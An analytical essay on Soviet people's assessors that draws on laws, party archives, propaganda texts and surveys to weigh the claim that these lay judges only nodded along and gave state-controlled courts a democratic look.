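# Soviet People's Assessors as Democratic Cover for State-Controlled Courts

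## What people's assessors were, and what calling them a facade claims

People's assessors were ordinary citizens who sat as members of Soviet trial courts. A court normally consisted of a full-time professional judge, who presided, and two assessors, who came from a factory, an office or a collective farm, served for a few days and went back to work. The three heard the evidence, then withdrew to decide by majority vote whether the accused was guilty, which law applied and what the sentence should be. Each had one vote, so in theory the two assessors could overrule the judge despite having no legal training. Lawyers call this a mixed court. The Bolsheviks created the institution within weeks of taking power in 1917. Other socialist states copied it, and several still had it after the Soviet Union collapsed.

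Russians nicknamed the people's assessors *kivaly*, "nodders", and critics have held that they gave a democratic look to verdicts that other people had already settled. Here "facade" means lay participation that does not affect rulings controlled elsewhere but makes them look as if the public had helped make them.

### One judge and two assessors

People's assessors had a different role from jurors. Gavrilova and Danshin (2025), in *Forms of Lay Participation in Justice in Russia and China*, explain that jurors decide questions of fact by themselves, and the judge then decides questions of law on the basis of their verdict. Assessors and the judge form a single board and decide both fact and law together. An assessor who disagreed with the judge therefore had to argue face to face, in a closed room, with someone who was usually the only lawyer present, which a juror never has to do.

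The Supreme Soviet of the USSR, the Soviet parliament, set out the basic rules in its judiciary act of August 16, 1938, *The Court System* (1938). Anyone with the right to vote could become an assessor. Assessors served at most ten days a year, unless a trial already under way ran longer. Workers and employees kept their full wages while they served, and other people got their expenses back. While serving, assessors had "all the rights of judges". One judge and two assessors tried cases in courts from the lowest, the people's court, up to the Supreme Court of the USSR when it tried a case itself, though the act allowed exceptions in which three professional members sat instead.

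The residents of a district elected the judges and assessors of the people's court by secret ballot for three-year terms. Both could lose office only through a recall by the electors or a criminal sentence. Only Communist Party organisations, trade unions, cooperatives, youth and cultural societies, and general meetings at factories, farms and military units could nominate candidates.

*The Soviet Court* (Terebilov, 1978), an official Soviet account for foreign readers, gives the fullest description of what an assessor could do in court. Before the trial, assessors could read all the material, including the case file, the written record of the investigation on which Soviet trials largely rested. They joined the judge in the preliminary session that decided whether the case was fit to be heard. At the trial they could question the accused, the witnesses and the experts, and examine exhibits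 and documents. In the deliberation room each member gave an opinion on whether the prosecution had proved the crime and whether the defendant was guilty. Nobody could abstain, and the presiding judge spoke and voted last. According to Gavrilova and Danshin, this order was meant to keep the judge from influencing the assessors.

A member outvoted by the other two still had to sign the judgment but had the right to write a dissenting opinion, which the court placed in the file and did not make public. According to Terebilov, a higher court then examined any case with such an opinion.

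The three members had equal votes, and the judge had neither a veto nor a casting vote. But they had very unequal parts in the process before the vote. Under the 1938 act the people's judge alone decided whether to open a prosecution on a complaint, put cases on the calendar, summoned the witnesses and presided at the sitting. Gavrilova and Danshin note that the judge also had a duty to explain the legal issues of the case to the assessors beforehand. This was sensible, since the assessors knew no law, but it meant that they learned what the law required from the person they would have to outvote if they disagreed.

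The lay majority existed only at the first trial. Three professional members of a higher court heard appeals, without assessors. A prosecutor who disliked a ruling could file a "protest", which also sent the case to the higher court. According to *The Bolshevik experience*, a chapter on Soviet law in *Reforming the Russian Legal System*, protests in criminal cases generally followed acquittals. If two assessors acquitted a defendant over the judge's objection, the higher court could therefore overturn the verdict a few weeks later.

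### From the decree of 1917 to the Constitution of 1977

In their first decree on the courts, published on December 7, 1917, the Bolsheviks abolished the tsarist courts, including the jury that Alexander II had introduced in 1864, and set up people's courts in which two lay members sat beside a full-time judge. They created separate revolutionary tribunals, each with a chairman and six assessors, to try cases of counter-revolution, sabotage and profiteering.

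The number of assessors on the bench varied for a few years. Decree No. 2, early in 1918, put twelve assessors and two alternates under one judge in criminal cases, which Gavrilova and Danshin see as a borrowing from the jury system the Bolsheviks had just abolished. Regulations of November 1918 provided for six assessors in the gravest cases and two in the rest. The 1922 statute for the Russian republic then set the bench at one judge and two assessors, which lasted until the end of the Soviet period, although a judge sitting alone could hear minor cases. This reduction may have weakened the assessors more than it seems. A doubtful assessor on a bench of seven could look for support among five others, but on a bench of three there was only one other, and if that one sided with the judge, the doubtful assessor was outvoted.

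The 1936 Constitution and the 1938 act introduced direct elections, which worked badly even by the official account. Terebilov concedes that each electoral district's list had between 100 and 150 candidates for assessor and that voters knew little about them. On June 22, 1941, the government removed assessors from military tribunals and widened the tribunals' powers; it restored the old rules after the war. In December 1958 the Supreme Soviet moved the election of assessors for people's courts to general meetings at workplaces and places of residence, where participants could at least discuss the candidates. It also cut assessors' terms from three years to two and lengthened judges' terms to five. Assessors now served up to two weeks a year.

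The minimum age also rose, from 18 in the early years to 23 and then, in 1958, to 25. Gavrilova and Danshin trace the limit of 23 to the 1938 act, whereas Kovalev, in *Selection of jurors and lay assessors in comparative Perspective*, traces it to a regulation of 1948. The 1938 text opens the office to any citizen with electoral rights and sets no other age limit, which supports Kovalev's date. He also reports that a former chairman of the Russian republic's Supreme Court defended the higher limit on the ground that a person who decides another's fate should have enough experience of life. The official case for assessors in general was the same, that they would bring to the bench what a law degree could not supply.

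By the 1970s there were about 600,000 people's assessors. Terebilov says that 40 per cent were industrial workers, nearly 15 per cent were farmers and over 40 per cent were women. He adds that the law set no restrictions based on political views. That may be true of the statutes, but it is doubtful in practice, because local party officials screened the candidates, and *Institute of People's Assessors in the Soviet Court*, a study centred on the 1920s, names party affiliation and worker or peasant origin as the main requirements. The 1977 Constitution kept the institution and repeated, in Article 154, the old formula that assessors have all the rights of a judge.

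Over the same decades, professional judges changed far more than the lay assessors did. *The Bolshevik experience* reports that most Soviet judges in the 1930s had no legal training, and that by the early 1960s more than 95 per cent had a higher legal education. A people's court in 1935 could easily have three members who had never studied law, while thirty years later it almost always had one lawyer and two laymen. If assessors deferred to judges because judges knew the law, they should have deferred more in the later period, so evidence from the 1960s and 1970s may not describe the 1930s.

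After the Soviet occupation of Latvia in 1940, assessors sat beside the judges there and had an equal vote, though most had no legal education, according to the Supreme Court of Latvia's *Tiesas piesēdētāju kartotēka un piesēdētājas sarakstīta grāmata*, an article on documents in the court's museum. The Chinese communists borrowed the model in the 1930s and have kept it, with changes. Mixed courts also survived the end of communist rule in Hungary, Poland and the former Czechoslovakia, and Kovalev found the Soviet type still in use in Belarus, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan. Russia brought back the jury and later stopped using assessors.

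### The nodders

The nickname *kivaly* comes from the Russian verb for nodding, because the two assessors beside the judge nodded when the judge spoke. The name stuck well enough that the title of Kovalev's 2004 article on lay judges in the post-Soviet states asked whether those states would choose an independent jury or a "Court of Nodders".

Other socialist countries have near equivalents. The title of *Double Whammy*, Xin He's study of Chinese courts, calls the assessors there "lackeys", though this is a scholar's verdict and may not reflect common speech. Gavrilova and Danshin report that a flattering name, "judges without a robe", is frequent in China. Soviet lawyers did not use the nickname in print as a finding, but some of them evidently worried about the same problem. Zarovneva's 1981 dissertation for the Kharkov law institute, *Проблемы повышения социальной активности народных заседателей*,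 dealt with the "problems of raising the social activity" of people's assessors in criminal cases. A title is weak evidence, but this one suggests that she thought assessors were not active enough.

The nickname shows that at least some people outside the courts believed that assessors followed the judge. They had seen assessors in the courtroom, where the judge did most of the talking, but not in deliberation, which took place behind closed doors. Some people who used the nickname may have served as assessors and known better, though we cannot tell from the word alone how many. The nickname also creates a difficulty for the facade thesis that its defenders seldom notice, and seeing it requires separating the thesis into its component claims.

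### Three claims in one

To call the assessors a facade is to assert at least the following:

1. The assessors did not change the outcomes of cases.
2. People outside the bench controlled the outcomes.
3. The presence of the assessors made the rulings more acceptable to the public.

These are different claims, and each can be true without the others. If a judge whom nobody instructed decided every case alone while two assessors agreed, the assessors changed nothing, but no outsider controlled the court either. If the party chose assessors for their loyalty and they pressed a wavering judge to convict, they changed the outcome on behalf of an outside power. Officials may also have put assessors on the bench to impress the public and failed to do so. Much writing on Soviet courts treats evidence for one of these claims as evidence for all of them. The US Federal Judicial Center, the research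 and education body of the American federal courts, describes the Soviet trial, with its assessors, defence counsel and appeals, and then refers to a "rule of law veneer" beneath which state security ran its own parallel system. That description concerns outside power and the courts as a whole, and it leaves open what two assessors did in an ordinary theft case.

To say that assessors changed nothing is to say that courts would have reached the same decisions without them. The best evidence would come from comparing the same kinds of case, before the same kinds of judge, with and without assessors. Soviet practice offers only poor comparisons. Judges sat alone in petty cases, which differ from serious cases in other ways too, and military tribunals lost their assessors just as the war changed the crimes, the penalties and the right of appeal. Without a clean comparison, researchers can ask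 assessors and judges about their deliberations or, better, observe the deliberations themselves. Written dissents and cases in which the assessors outvoted the judge would also be evidence, though their presence would show more than their absence.

Evidence about outside control has to cover the judge at least as much as the assessors, including who could appoint and dismiss judges, what instructions they received, and whether officials telephoned them. Informal instructions from party or state officials on how to decide a case are usually called "telephone law", and they leave few written records. Officials could also have the power to control a court without using it in a given case. People's courts heard about 95 per cent of all first-instance cases, and the list in the 1938 act includes murder and robbery but also slander, inheritance, unpaid alimony and shopkeepers who gave short weight.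 It is hard to believe that officials took an interest in every alimony suit. Counter-revolutionary offences went to the regional courts, which also had assessors, and it is easy to believe that officials took an interest in those cases. A claim of outside control that does not specify the kind of case is likely to be true of some trials and false of most.

The claim about public acceptance requires evidence of perceived legitimacy, meaning how far people regarded the courts as entitled to decide and felt bound by their rulings, whether or not the rulings were just. Facts about the courtroom cannot establish this. Ideally, the evidence would compare people's reactions to the same ruling from benches with and without lay members. Official statements about popular justice show only what the authorities hoped for.

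However, assessors could plausibly have made rulings more acceptable through their work outside court, as well as by being seen on the bench. The 1938 act gave courts the task of educating citizens in loyalty, labour discipline and respect for law, and Gavrilova and Danshin count legal education and crime prevention among the assessors' own functions. According to Terebilov, assessors gave talks on legal subjects to the people who had elected them, did "explanatory work" among the population and helped judges check that judgments were carried out. Each year, many people therefore returned to their factories and farms having taken part in sentencing and ready to explain it. If the assessors made rulings more acceptable, they may have done so there more than in court. They may also have become more accepting of the rulings themselves, since it is awkward to denounce a verdict one has signed.

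The more widely people used the nickname "nodders," the more it supports the belief that assessors were passive, and the more it undermines the claim that they made the courts look democratic. If everybody knew that the assessors just nodded along, it is hard to see how their presence made anyone trust the verdicts. The claim could still hold if only a minority scoffed, or if people mocked the assessors but still preferred a court with them to one without. Both are possible, but each is a further claim about public opinion that needs its own evidence.

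### Why agreement settles so little

A low count of disagreements with the judge is only weak evidence that assessors deserved the nickname "nodders." A panel that agreed after real thought would leave the same record as one whose assessors simply deferred to the judge, a single judgment with three signatures.

Suppose that assessors think entirely for themselves, and that each would reach the judge's verdict 95 per cent of the time because most cases that come to trial are fairly clear. If the two assessors' disagreements with the judge are statistically independent, at least one assessor will disagree in a little under 10 per cent of cases. Both will disagree, and so outvote the judge, in 0.05 × 0.05 of cases, or one in 400. Now suppose that the disagreements cluster in hard cases. Everyone agrees in nine cases out of ten, and in the tenth each assessor independently has an even chance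 of disagreeing with the judge. Each assessor still agrees with the judge 95 per cent of the time, but the two now outvote the judge in one case in 40. The judge is outvoted ten times as often in the second scenario as in the first, but rarely in either, even though the assessors think for themselves in both.

A disagreement among the members of the court reached the archive only if it survived the discussion and the outvoted member then used the right to write a dissent. If one judgment in 200 carries a dissenting opinion, assessors may have disagreed in one case in 200 and always written it down. They may equally have disagreed in one case in ten and written down only one disagreement in twenty.

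Both assessors and judges had reasons to leave disagreements unrecorded. An assessor with a few days left to serve, no legal vocabulary and a factory shift to return to had little to gain from writing an opinion that the public would never read. A dissent sent the case to a higher court, so the judge had a motive to persuade a reluctant assessor, and a stubborn assessor had some bargaining power. If the judge wanted five years and the assessors three, they might settle on four. All of them would sign, and the file would show a unanimous bench even though the assessors had shortened the sentence by a year. The same would happen if an assessor pointed out a weakness in the evidence during the discussion and the judge gave way. A search for dissents will miss this kind of influence.

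The number of dissents is still useful evidence. A high rate would be strong evidence against the picture of the nodding assessor, since people who merely nod do not write opinions. A rate near zero over many thousands of cases would also matter. If independent assessors differ from the judge in one case in ten, a hundred unanimous votes in a row would be almost impossible by chance, and something other than clear cases would have to explain them. But the record contains only written dissents, with no tally of votes, and nobody knows how often thoughtful laymen in these courts would have disagreed. *The Bolshevik experience* concludes cautiously that the assessors' impact on decisions "is not known" because courts voted in closed chambers. Observers assume that the judge's prestige and education decided most cases, which is reasonable but unproven.

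It would help to compare how often assessors dissented with how often professional judges did on the three-member panels that heard appeals. If those judges also hardly ever dissented, then rare dissent by assessors is mainly evidence about Soviet panels in general, where every member had reasons to avoid trouble, and only weak evidence about the assessors themselves.

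## What laws, party records and propaganda show about who controlled verdicts

Court deliberations left few records, but the offices around the courts produced many, including election rules, lists of approved candidates, instructions on recalling judges, and statistics on verdicts. These documents do not show how a particular panel voted, but they are good evidence of who could influence the vote and when. That influence began with the selection of judges and assessors.

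### How a worker became an assessor

Control over the choice of assessors was loose at first. In early 1918 the new courts often picked them at random, according to The Insider's *Devil vs. Advocate*, an article on Soviet defence lawyers. By 1922, according to *Institute of People's Assessors in the Soviet Court*, general meetings of workers, peasants and soldiers were electing them, and party membership and class origin mattered more than a candidate's education and skills.

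The fullest description of the later procedure is in a propaganda text, Talvik's *Rahvakaasistujad Eesti NSV kohtutes* ("People's Assessors in the Courts of the Estonian SSR", 1962), which explained the system to agitators, the party volunteers who talked politics with workers and neighbours. Talvik headed the department for draft laws in a government legal commission and knew the rules well. The presidium of Estonia's Supreme Soviet fixed the number of assessors for each court, on average 75 for every judge. The executive committee of the district or town soviet, the local government, divided that number among workplaces according to their size. Party organisations, trade unions, the youth league and similar bodies then called meetings, where anyone present could propose a candidate. The meeting voted on each name by open ballot. The minutes, which had to record whether each new assessor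 belonged to the party, went to the executive committee, which drew up the final list and issued the certificates.

Any voter at the meeting could nominate someone, which gave ordinary people a real chance to influence the choice. But officials decided how many places each workplace received, and people voted in front of their colleagues and probably their managers. The 1958 reform moved the choice of assessors to these meetings, where voters knew the candidates, but it ended the secret ballot. Talvik explains the benefit of knowing the candidates but does not discuss the loss of the secret ballot.

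In 1960 these meetings elected 4,350 assessors in Estonia. About 31 per cent were workers, 19 per cent collective farmers and 45 per cent white-collar employees, and 80 people had law degrees. Party members made up 40.5 per cent, several times their share of the adult population. If courts had drawn assessors at random from this pool, about 65 per cent of benches would have had at least one party member among their two assessors (1 − 0.595²). Where the judge also belonged to the party, its members would have had a majority on those benches. Party membership does not prove obedience, and about a third of benches would have had no party member as an assessor. Still, selection had gone some way towards making assessors reliable before any trial began.

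### Who chose the judge

Citizens first used their right under the 1936 Constitution to elect people's judges between December 19, 1948, and February 20, 1949, according to *Elections and Recall of Judges in People's Court* (Pastukhov, 2026). Pastukhov's account is useful because he defends the system as real popular control, yet reports much that makes it hard to defend.

His best evidence comes from party archives in the Kursk region. A memorandum of November 25, 1948, records that the bureau of a district party committee approved the candidates for judge and sent their papers to the regional committee. The chairman of the regional court reported on the candidates to the local office of the Ministry of Justice, which informed the party department responsible for court staff. The head of that department reported to the regional party secretary, who sent an account to the Central Committee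 in Moscow after the vote. Ilyina and Bogdanova, who studied these files, concluded that there were no free elections to the people's courts. Personnel officials and the ministry picked the names about six months ahead, the law enforcement agencies vetted them, and the party gave final approval. Factories and unions then "nominated" the candidates.

Turnout in these first elections was about 99.87 per cent, and about 0.7 per cent of voters rejected every candidate. Pastukhov thinks this may indicate public trust, but he also mentions an active official campaign to get people to the polls. A result so close to unanimous would look the same whether voters trusted the candidates or saw no point in opposing them.

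Pastukhov has better arguments, the first being that Soviet doctrine of the time treated state and society as one, so vetting by the party was control by the people. He adds that some judges had taken bribes and stolen evidence during the recent war, and somebody had to keep such people out. Finally, he argues that ordinary voters cannot assess a lawyer's competence, so officials should check it first and leave voters to say whom they trust. The argument from doctrine does not resolve the problem, since it would make any party decision popular by definition. The argument from competence is reasonable, and many democracies vet their judges. However, it depends on voters being able to refuse a vetted candidate, and a contest with 0.7 per cent opposition gives little reason to think they could. Pastukhov concedes that the elections were not democratic enough, and blames the hard conditions of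 the time.

The judges who won these elections had little professional standing of their own. Of the 87 elected in the Kursk region, seven had a law degree, 58 had secondary legal training, and 22 had no legal education. Such judges owed their positions almost entirely to the committee that had approved them.

Judges also had to think about re-election, at first every three years and later every five. Pastukhov reports that regional court judges, on instructions from party bodies, took an active part in choosing candidates. These regional judges supervised the people's courts and knew nearly every judge's work and character. They recommended more than half of sitting judges. The rest were not recommended because of ill health, age or a move, and sometimes because of their conduct. The court that heard appeals against a judge's rulings therefore also advised on whether the judge should keep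 the job.

Under the 1938 act, only the voters or a criminal court could remove a judge, but there was no procedure for a recall vote, and executive committees went on dismissing judges illegally. The republics adopted recall rules in 1961 and 1962. A public organisation or a workplace meeting could propose a recall, the judge could reply, and the executive committee checked the paperwork and called meetings that voted by open ballot. One ground for recall was that the judge had "not justified the trust" of the voters, which the legal historian Sevryukov, cited by Pastukhov, objects was loose enough for officials to get rid of judges they disliked. Executive committees could also still end a judge's term early for "valid reasons", and the Supreme Court of the Russian republic repeatedly drew attention to this practice. Terebilov, by contrast, assured foreign readers that strict regulation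 made it impossible to recall a judge whose rulings complied with the law.

Voters could recall assessors much as they could recall judges, but Talvik adds that the special regulation on disciplining judges did not apply to assessors. Assessors also had less to lose from recall, which ended two weeks of unpaid honorary service a year rather than a career.

### The telephone

Telephone law is the best-known form of outside control and the hardest to measure. Under Gorbachev, the Soviet press began to publish estimates of how often it happened. An American lawyer who visited Soviet courts with a human rights mission in 1989 reported in The New York Review of Books that, according to these press reports, party officials spoke to the presiding judge in about 10 per cent of cases. Gleb Changuli, a law professor in Kiev, told him that officials in Ukraine telephoned in about 12 per cent of criminal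 cases and expected the judge to take their advice. The chief judge of the Leningrad court accepted the 10 per cent figure but maintained that the callers in his city were merely curious.

Such calls would have been hard to count, so these figures are at best informed guesses. The Leningrad judge's admission is stronger evidence, since he had every reason to deny that the calls took place. His explanation does little to defend him, because a judge who knew that a party official was curious about a case also knew that the official would hear the outcome.

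The callers rang the judge, and nobody in the report mentions a call to an assessor. At a trial the visitor attended in Kiev, two women in their fifties sat beside the judge. Officially, all three would decide the case together, but he expected the women to defer to the judge. He could not follow them into the deliberation room.

Even if judges received telephone calls in 10 per cent of cases, those calls cannot explain how Soviet courts behaved in general. Western experts estimated that the courts acquitted about 1 per cent of defendants. If every call demanded and secured a conviction, the other ninety cases in every hundred would have produced about one acquittal, so judges who received no call would still have convicted almost everyone.

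### How acquittals nearly disappeared

Peter Solomon, a political scientist at the University of Toronto and the leading Western historian of Soviet criminal justice, asked in *The Case of the Vanishing Acquittal* (1987) why acquittals, once fairly ordinary in Soviet courts, became so rare. According to the passage that Skoblik (2022) quotes in *Coping with the undesired consequences of jury reform*, the acquittal rate began to fall drastically in the late 1940s, and by the 1970s and 1980s acquittals had "practically disappeared". An annotation of Solomon's article in a law school's bibliography places the decrease after Stalin's death in 1953. The two datings are compatible if the fall began in Stalin's last years and continued long after his death, which would mean that terror did not sustain it.

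Solomon's explanation is that judges and prosecutors feared for their careers, since their superiors could hold them accountable for cases that did not stand up. Skoblik connects this with the planned economy. Officials brought the idea of fulfilling a plan into criminal justice and treated an acquittal as a factory treats defective goods, as proof that somebody had done bad work.

An acquittal could harm the investigator, the prosecutor and the judge. By the time a case came to trial, an investigator had built it, a prosecutor had approved the indictment, and the accused had often spent months in custody on a prosecutor's order. In the Kiev case, the manager of a clothing shop and a coworker were accused of embezzling money they had used to buy raincoat cloth outside the official supply system. The manager had been in detention for a year, and if the court had acquitted him, someone would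 have had to answer for that year. The prosecutor therefore had a strong reason to file a protest against an acquittal. If the higher court, which had no assessors, had then overturned the verdict, the reversal would have counted against the trial judge, whose next term depended partly on the regional court's opinion. Reversals could be common. In the late 1940s, the regional court in Khakassia, in southern Siberia, annulled almost a third of the people's courts' decisions, which Pastukhov attributes to the judges' poor training.

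According to Talvik, a bench with doubts could send the case back for further investigation, close it, or release a minor offender into the care of a workplace that asked for him, and none of these counted as an acquittal. Prosecutors who feared failing in court also had reason to drop weak cases early. Defence lawyers told the American visitor that they could do most for a client before the trial, while the investigator might still reduce or dismiss the charges. A very low acquittal rate therefore reflects both timid judges and cautious prosecutors, and the rate alone doesn't show how much each contributed or how many innocent people were convicted.

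The near-disappearance of acquittals is probably the best evidence in the official record that assessors seldom determined the verdict. Throughout these decades, assessors held two of the three votes and had no judicial careers to protect, and no change in their powers coincided with the decline. If they had regularly decided cases independently, career pressure on judges and prosecutors should have had only a limited effect on verdicts. The evidence is not conclusive, because prosecutors who dropped weak cases would have left even independent assessors with few defendants to acquit.

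### Why the judge was enough

For anyone who wanted to control verdicts in a court with one judge and some 75 assessors, each serving for a couple of weeks, the judge was plainly the better target. Instructing the assessors would have taken more work and been harder to keep secret, since an assessor who worked in a factory could tell the whole workshop about a call from the party committee.

The procedure also gave a judge who wanted a conviction an early advantage over the assessors. In Estonia, a judge who agreed with the indictment sent the accused to trial without consulting assessors. The question went to a preparatory session with two assessors only if the judge disagreed, so assessors could help stop a case at this stage only when the judge already doubted it.

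If an assessor dissented in a people's court and nobody appealed, the court had to send the file to the chairman of the republic's Supreme Court, who decided whether to protest against the judgment. This formally protected the dissenter, but in practice it also drew a senior official's attention to a judge who had failed to get a unanimous decision.

This evidence supports a limited version of the claim that people outside the bench controlled verdicts. Solomon's *Soviet Criminal Justice Under Stalin* (1996) describes judges, investigators and prosecutors as subordinate to political leaders at every level and subject to their direction. In most cases, though, those leaders probably did not choose the verdict. Party and justice officials decided who became a judge, and they made some verdicts riskier for judges than others. A judge in an ordinary theft case could feel quite independent and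 still know which verdict would cause trouble.

Officials who controlled the judge controlled the verdict only if the assessors went along. The election rules, the Kursk files and the estimates of telephone calls show that officials could steer a judge, but not whether the assessors then agreed. To establish what happened in a given case, a historian would need both evidence of the pressure and an account of the discussion that followed.

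### What the state told its citizens

Talvik's brochure shows what Soviet agitators were supposed to say about people's assessors. Talvik called them true representatives of the people, whose knowledge of life and politics helped the court do its work and bound it to the masses. In 1960 the country had elected more than 450,000 of them. Shorter terms let more people serve, which fitted the 1961 party programme's plan for state bodies to gradually become bodies of social self-government. Talvik added that the law forbade anyone to press judges or assessors to depart from it, and forbade members of the bench to influence one another.

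Terebilov made a similar case to foreigners, with more emphasis on class. He said that every court serves the ruling class, and that Soviet courts differed from others in admitting it and in serving the workers. A factory worker on the bench was visible proof of that claim. He also anticipated the objection that judges who had to report regularly to their voters might not be independent. He answered that these reports dealt with crime prevention and the court's work in general and gave voters no say in particular cases, but he did not discuss reports to party secretaries.

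Talvik and Terebilov both attacked Western courts, and their attacks are more revealing than their praise of Soviet ones. According to Talvik, property requirements kept workers off English and American juries, and lower-court judges in the United States heard between 85 and 95 per cent of cases alone. Jurors never saw the case file and could only answer whether the accused was guilty. Above all, Talvik argued, it mattered who picked suitable people from the list, and in capitalist countries this was an official or a commission. Terebilov said that judges appointed by a president must agree, "willy-nilly", with the president's opinion.

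The general principle is sensible, since people who choose the judges have power over the judgments. The Soviet courts fail by the same principle, because the Kursk files show that party committees approved their judges. Neither writer applied it to those courts. Talvik mentions party organisations among the bodies that called meetings and nominated candidates, but does not mention committees approving judges in advance.

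In the brochure, written soon after the party had publicly condemned Stalin, Talvik acknowledged "gross arbitrariness" under him and the rehabilitation of honest citizens who had been its victims. On the same page, Talvik claimed that Lenin's principles for the courts had survived every reorganisation and proved correct. But if those principles had been in force all along, they had failed to prevent the abuses. A listener at a factory meeting might have noticed this, and the agitator could only have promised that the new laws were better.

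The state also held more court hearings at workplaces in these years. Estonian people's courts heard 9 per cent of their cases at factories, farms and building sites in 1959 and 25 per cent in 1961. Over roughly the same period, the share of cases in which workplaces or public organisations sent their own accusers or defenders rose from 8 to 24 per cent. Officials valued these hearings for their educational effect on the audience, and to that extent the appearance of public participation was a declared aim of policy.

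It is less clear why a dictatorship kept assessors at all. According to Solomon, Stalin treated criminal law as a political resource that did not require public consent. If that is right, winning consent cannot have been the main reason for keeping assessors through the 1930s and 1940s. They may have survived because they were cheap and nobody gained by abolishing them. Most of the effort to publicize them may have come after Stalin.

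### Laymen who did as they liked, and laymen the state relied on

Some early assessors were not nodders. Sergei Kobyakov, a lawyer trained under the tsars, recalled in his memoirs that in early 1918 the bench often included elderly women whom hunger had driven into the Communist Party. He wrote that a few touching phrases from the defence would make them cry, and that the sentences were absurdly mild. In one case he describes, a soldier just back from German captivity had shot a policeman dead for insulting a comrade. The soldier spoke of his sufferings at the front, the assessors wept, and the court found him guilty of murder and sentenced him to a public reprimand.

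Kobyakov was a skilled advocate from the old bar and may have embellished his account of the new courts. But it is plausible for those months, when courts picked assessors haphazardly and the state had not yet built the hierarchy of supervision that later put pressure on judges. *Institute of People's Assessors in the Soviet Court*, which draws on archives from the Urals, concludes that assessors were a definite check on arbitrariness in the courts in the 1920s. If so, they could affect outcomes even after the party had begun to select them by class and party membership, perhaps because judges were still poorly trained and had less authority over them.

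The regime could also rely on laymen when it suited its purposes. In the early 1920s people's courts were overloaded with petty cases. Solomon's *Criminalization and Decriminalization in Soviet Criminal Policy, 1917-1941* traces this to the revolution, when the Bolsheviks abolished the peasant courts and administrative fines that had dealt with minor offences under the tsars, which left these offences to the ordinary courts. In 1924 more than half of all convictions in the Russian republic were for home brewing and timber poaching, and the average people's judge handled 795 cases, more than two for every day of the year. It is hard to imagine that courts with this workload deliberated for long or that a party committee followed each case.

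The government moved much of this caseload to the police, who imposed fines, and later to lay bodies. Comrades' courts sat in factories, and "village social courts" dealt with quarrels in the countryside. Solomon finds that the village courts proved more viable. Diversion did not relieve the people's courts for long, because new cases replaced the old ones. Party leaders had turned to lay justice mainly because the professional courts were overloaded, and the cases they trusted laymen to decide were insults, scuffles and petty thefts.

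Under Khrushchev, comrades' courts spread again, and in June 1961 Estonia gave workplace collectives the right to send "parasites", people who avoided socially useful work, to compulsory labour in another district for two to five years. A people's court with two assessors could do the same. Laymen therefore had real power over people's lives, but they exercised it in a campaign that the authorities had launched and defined, so a sincere and active assessor could serve state policy as well as a passive one.

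### Verdicts without a court

Assessors had no part in the worst Soviet repression, because the state carried out most of it without a trial. The Cheka, the first Soviet security police, could shoot people or send them to camps on its own authority. During the Great Terror, from the summer of 1937 to November 1938, panels of three officials known as troikas passed sentences with neither the accused nor a defence lawyer present. The Insider gives the figures most historians accept, at least 1.2 million arrests and about 700,000 executions. Investigators followed the forms of an ordinary criminal case up to the point where a trial would have begun.

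The ordinary courts meanwhile kept working. Solomon's *Soviet Criminal Justice and the Great Terror* takes up the American legal scholar Harold Berman's observation that law and force existed side by side even in Stalin's Russia, and that officials kept the two surprisingly separate. Assessors did not sit on the troikas, so they could not make troika sentences look like the people's justice. Because the leadership had another way to deal with its enemies, it had less need to dictate verdicts in ordinary courts, and panels there may have had more freedom than the terror suggests.

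Getting a case moved to a court could save a life. When the police arrested the composer Tikhon Khrennikov's brothers, he sent complaints to everyone he could think of and persuaded influential friends to write too. A court eventually heard the case of one brother, Nikolai. The family hired a well-known advocate, Ilya Braude, the prosecution's witnesses refused to testify, and Nikolai was released immediately. The Insider leaves open whether Braude's skill or his reputation made the difference, and does not mention who sat beside the judge.

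## What assessors said in surveys in the Soviet Far East and Rostov

Soviet lawyers were slow to ask assessors whether they went along with the judge. More than forty years after the first decree on the courts, Avrakh (1960) remarked in *Участие народных заседателей в осуществлении правосудия по уголовным делам* ("The Participation of People's Assessors in Administering Justice in Criminal Cases") that nobody had yet written a dissertation or monograph on the subject. The work was the printed summary of Avrakh's own Moscow University dissertation.

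Avrakh's figures describe who the assessors were. In 1925 the district courts of the Tatar republic, on the Volga, had 9,229 assessors, of whom about 14 per cent were women and 8 per cent belonged to the party or its youth league. In Estonia in 1960, party members alone made up 40.5 per cent. The two regions differ in much else, but the gap suggests how much selection had tightened in 35 years. On how assessors behaved, Avrakh says only that a judge and two assessors coped fully with complicated cases and passed lawful, well-founded sentences in the overwhelming majority of them. This doesn't show whether the assessors influenced the decisions, because a judge could have reached such sentences alone while they looked on.

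### Zarovneva's questionnaires

Zarovneva surveyed assessors for her 1981 dissertation at the Far Eastern State University in Vladivostok. She had been an assessor in the people's court of the city's Frunzensky district from 1973 to 1975. She gave questionnaires to 480 assessors and 100 people's judges in Primorsky krai, the province around Vladivostok, then interviewed 200 assessors and 50 judges to clarify the answers. To find out what assessors had done at trials, she went through 150 criminal case files with a standard form. She also read the minutes of 50 preparatory sessions held at the Frunzensky court from 1973 to 1975.

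Zarovneva does not explain in her summary how she chose the 480 or whether they answered anonymously. An assessor who thought the court might see the form had reason to exaggerate his diligence and courage, so the many answers that reflect badly on assessors are the most trustworthy. She also gives no figures from the judges' answers, which might have shown whether judges noticed the disagreements that assessors remembered.

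### Coming to the case unprepared

In Primorsky krai most assessors barely used their right to read the case file. Of the 480, 7 per cent saw the file some days before the hearing, 30 per cent on the day, and 47 per cent only once the hearing was under way, while 10 per cent never looked at it. Zarovneva does not account for the remaining 6 per cent. Of those who looked, 9 per cent read the whole file, or about 36 of the 480, and the rest read parts of it. If courts paired assessors at random, neither assessor would have read the whole file on about 85 per cent of benches.

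The judge had normally read the file in order to send the case to trial. So on most benches only the judge could say with confidence whether a witness had changed her story since the investigation, and the assessors had to take the judge's word for it.

This is weaker evidence of nodding than it looks, though. The file held the investigator's version of events, and an assessor who had studied it for three days might have come to court half convinced of the defendant's guilt. Jurors decide on what they hear in the courtroom and are not faulted for it. But jurors deliberate with people who know as little as they do, while an assessor who had leafed through the file during the hearing deliberated with a judge who knew it well.

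### Disagreements that nobody heard

Zarovneva reports on 120 assessors who had disagreed with the judge. Of these, 38 per cent (about 46) said they had pretended to agree because they considered the judge's opinion more competent, and 30 per cent (36) said they had given up their opinion and joined the majority because they were afraid of being isolated.

The 120 probably came from the 480 who filled in the questionnaire. If so, a quarter of the respondents admitted to having disagreed with a judge. The nickname is unfair to what these people thought, but it describes fairly accurately what many of them did. Of the other 360, some must have agreed with the judge after thinking about the case, others may have had no opinion, and some perhaps preferred not to mention a disagreement on a form.

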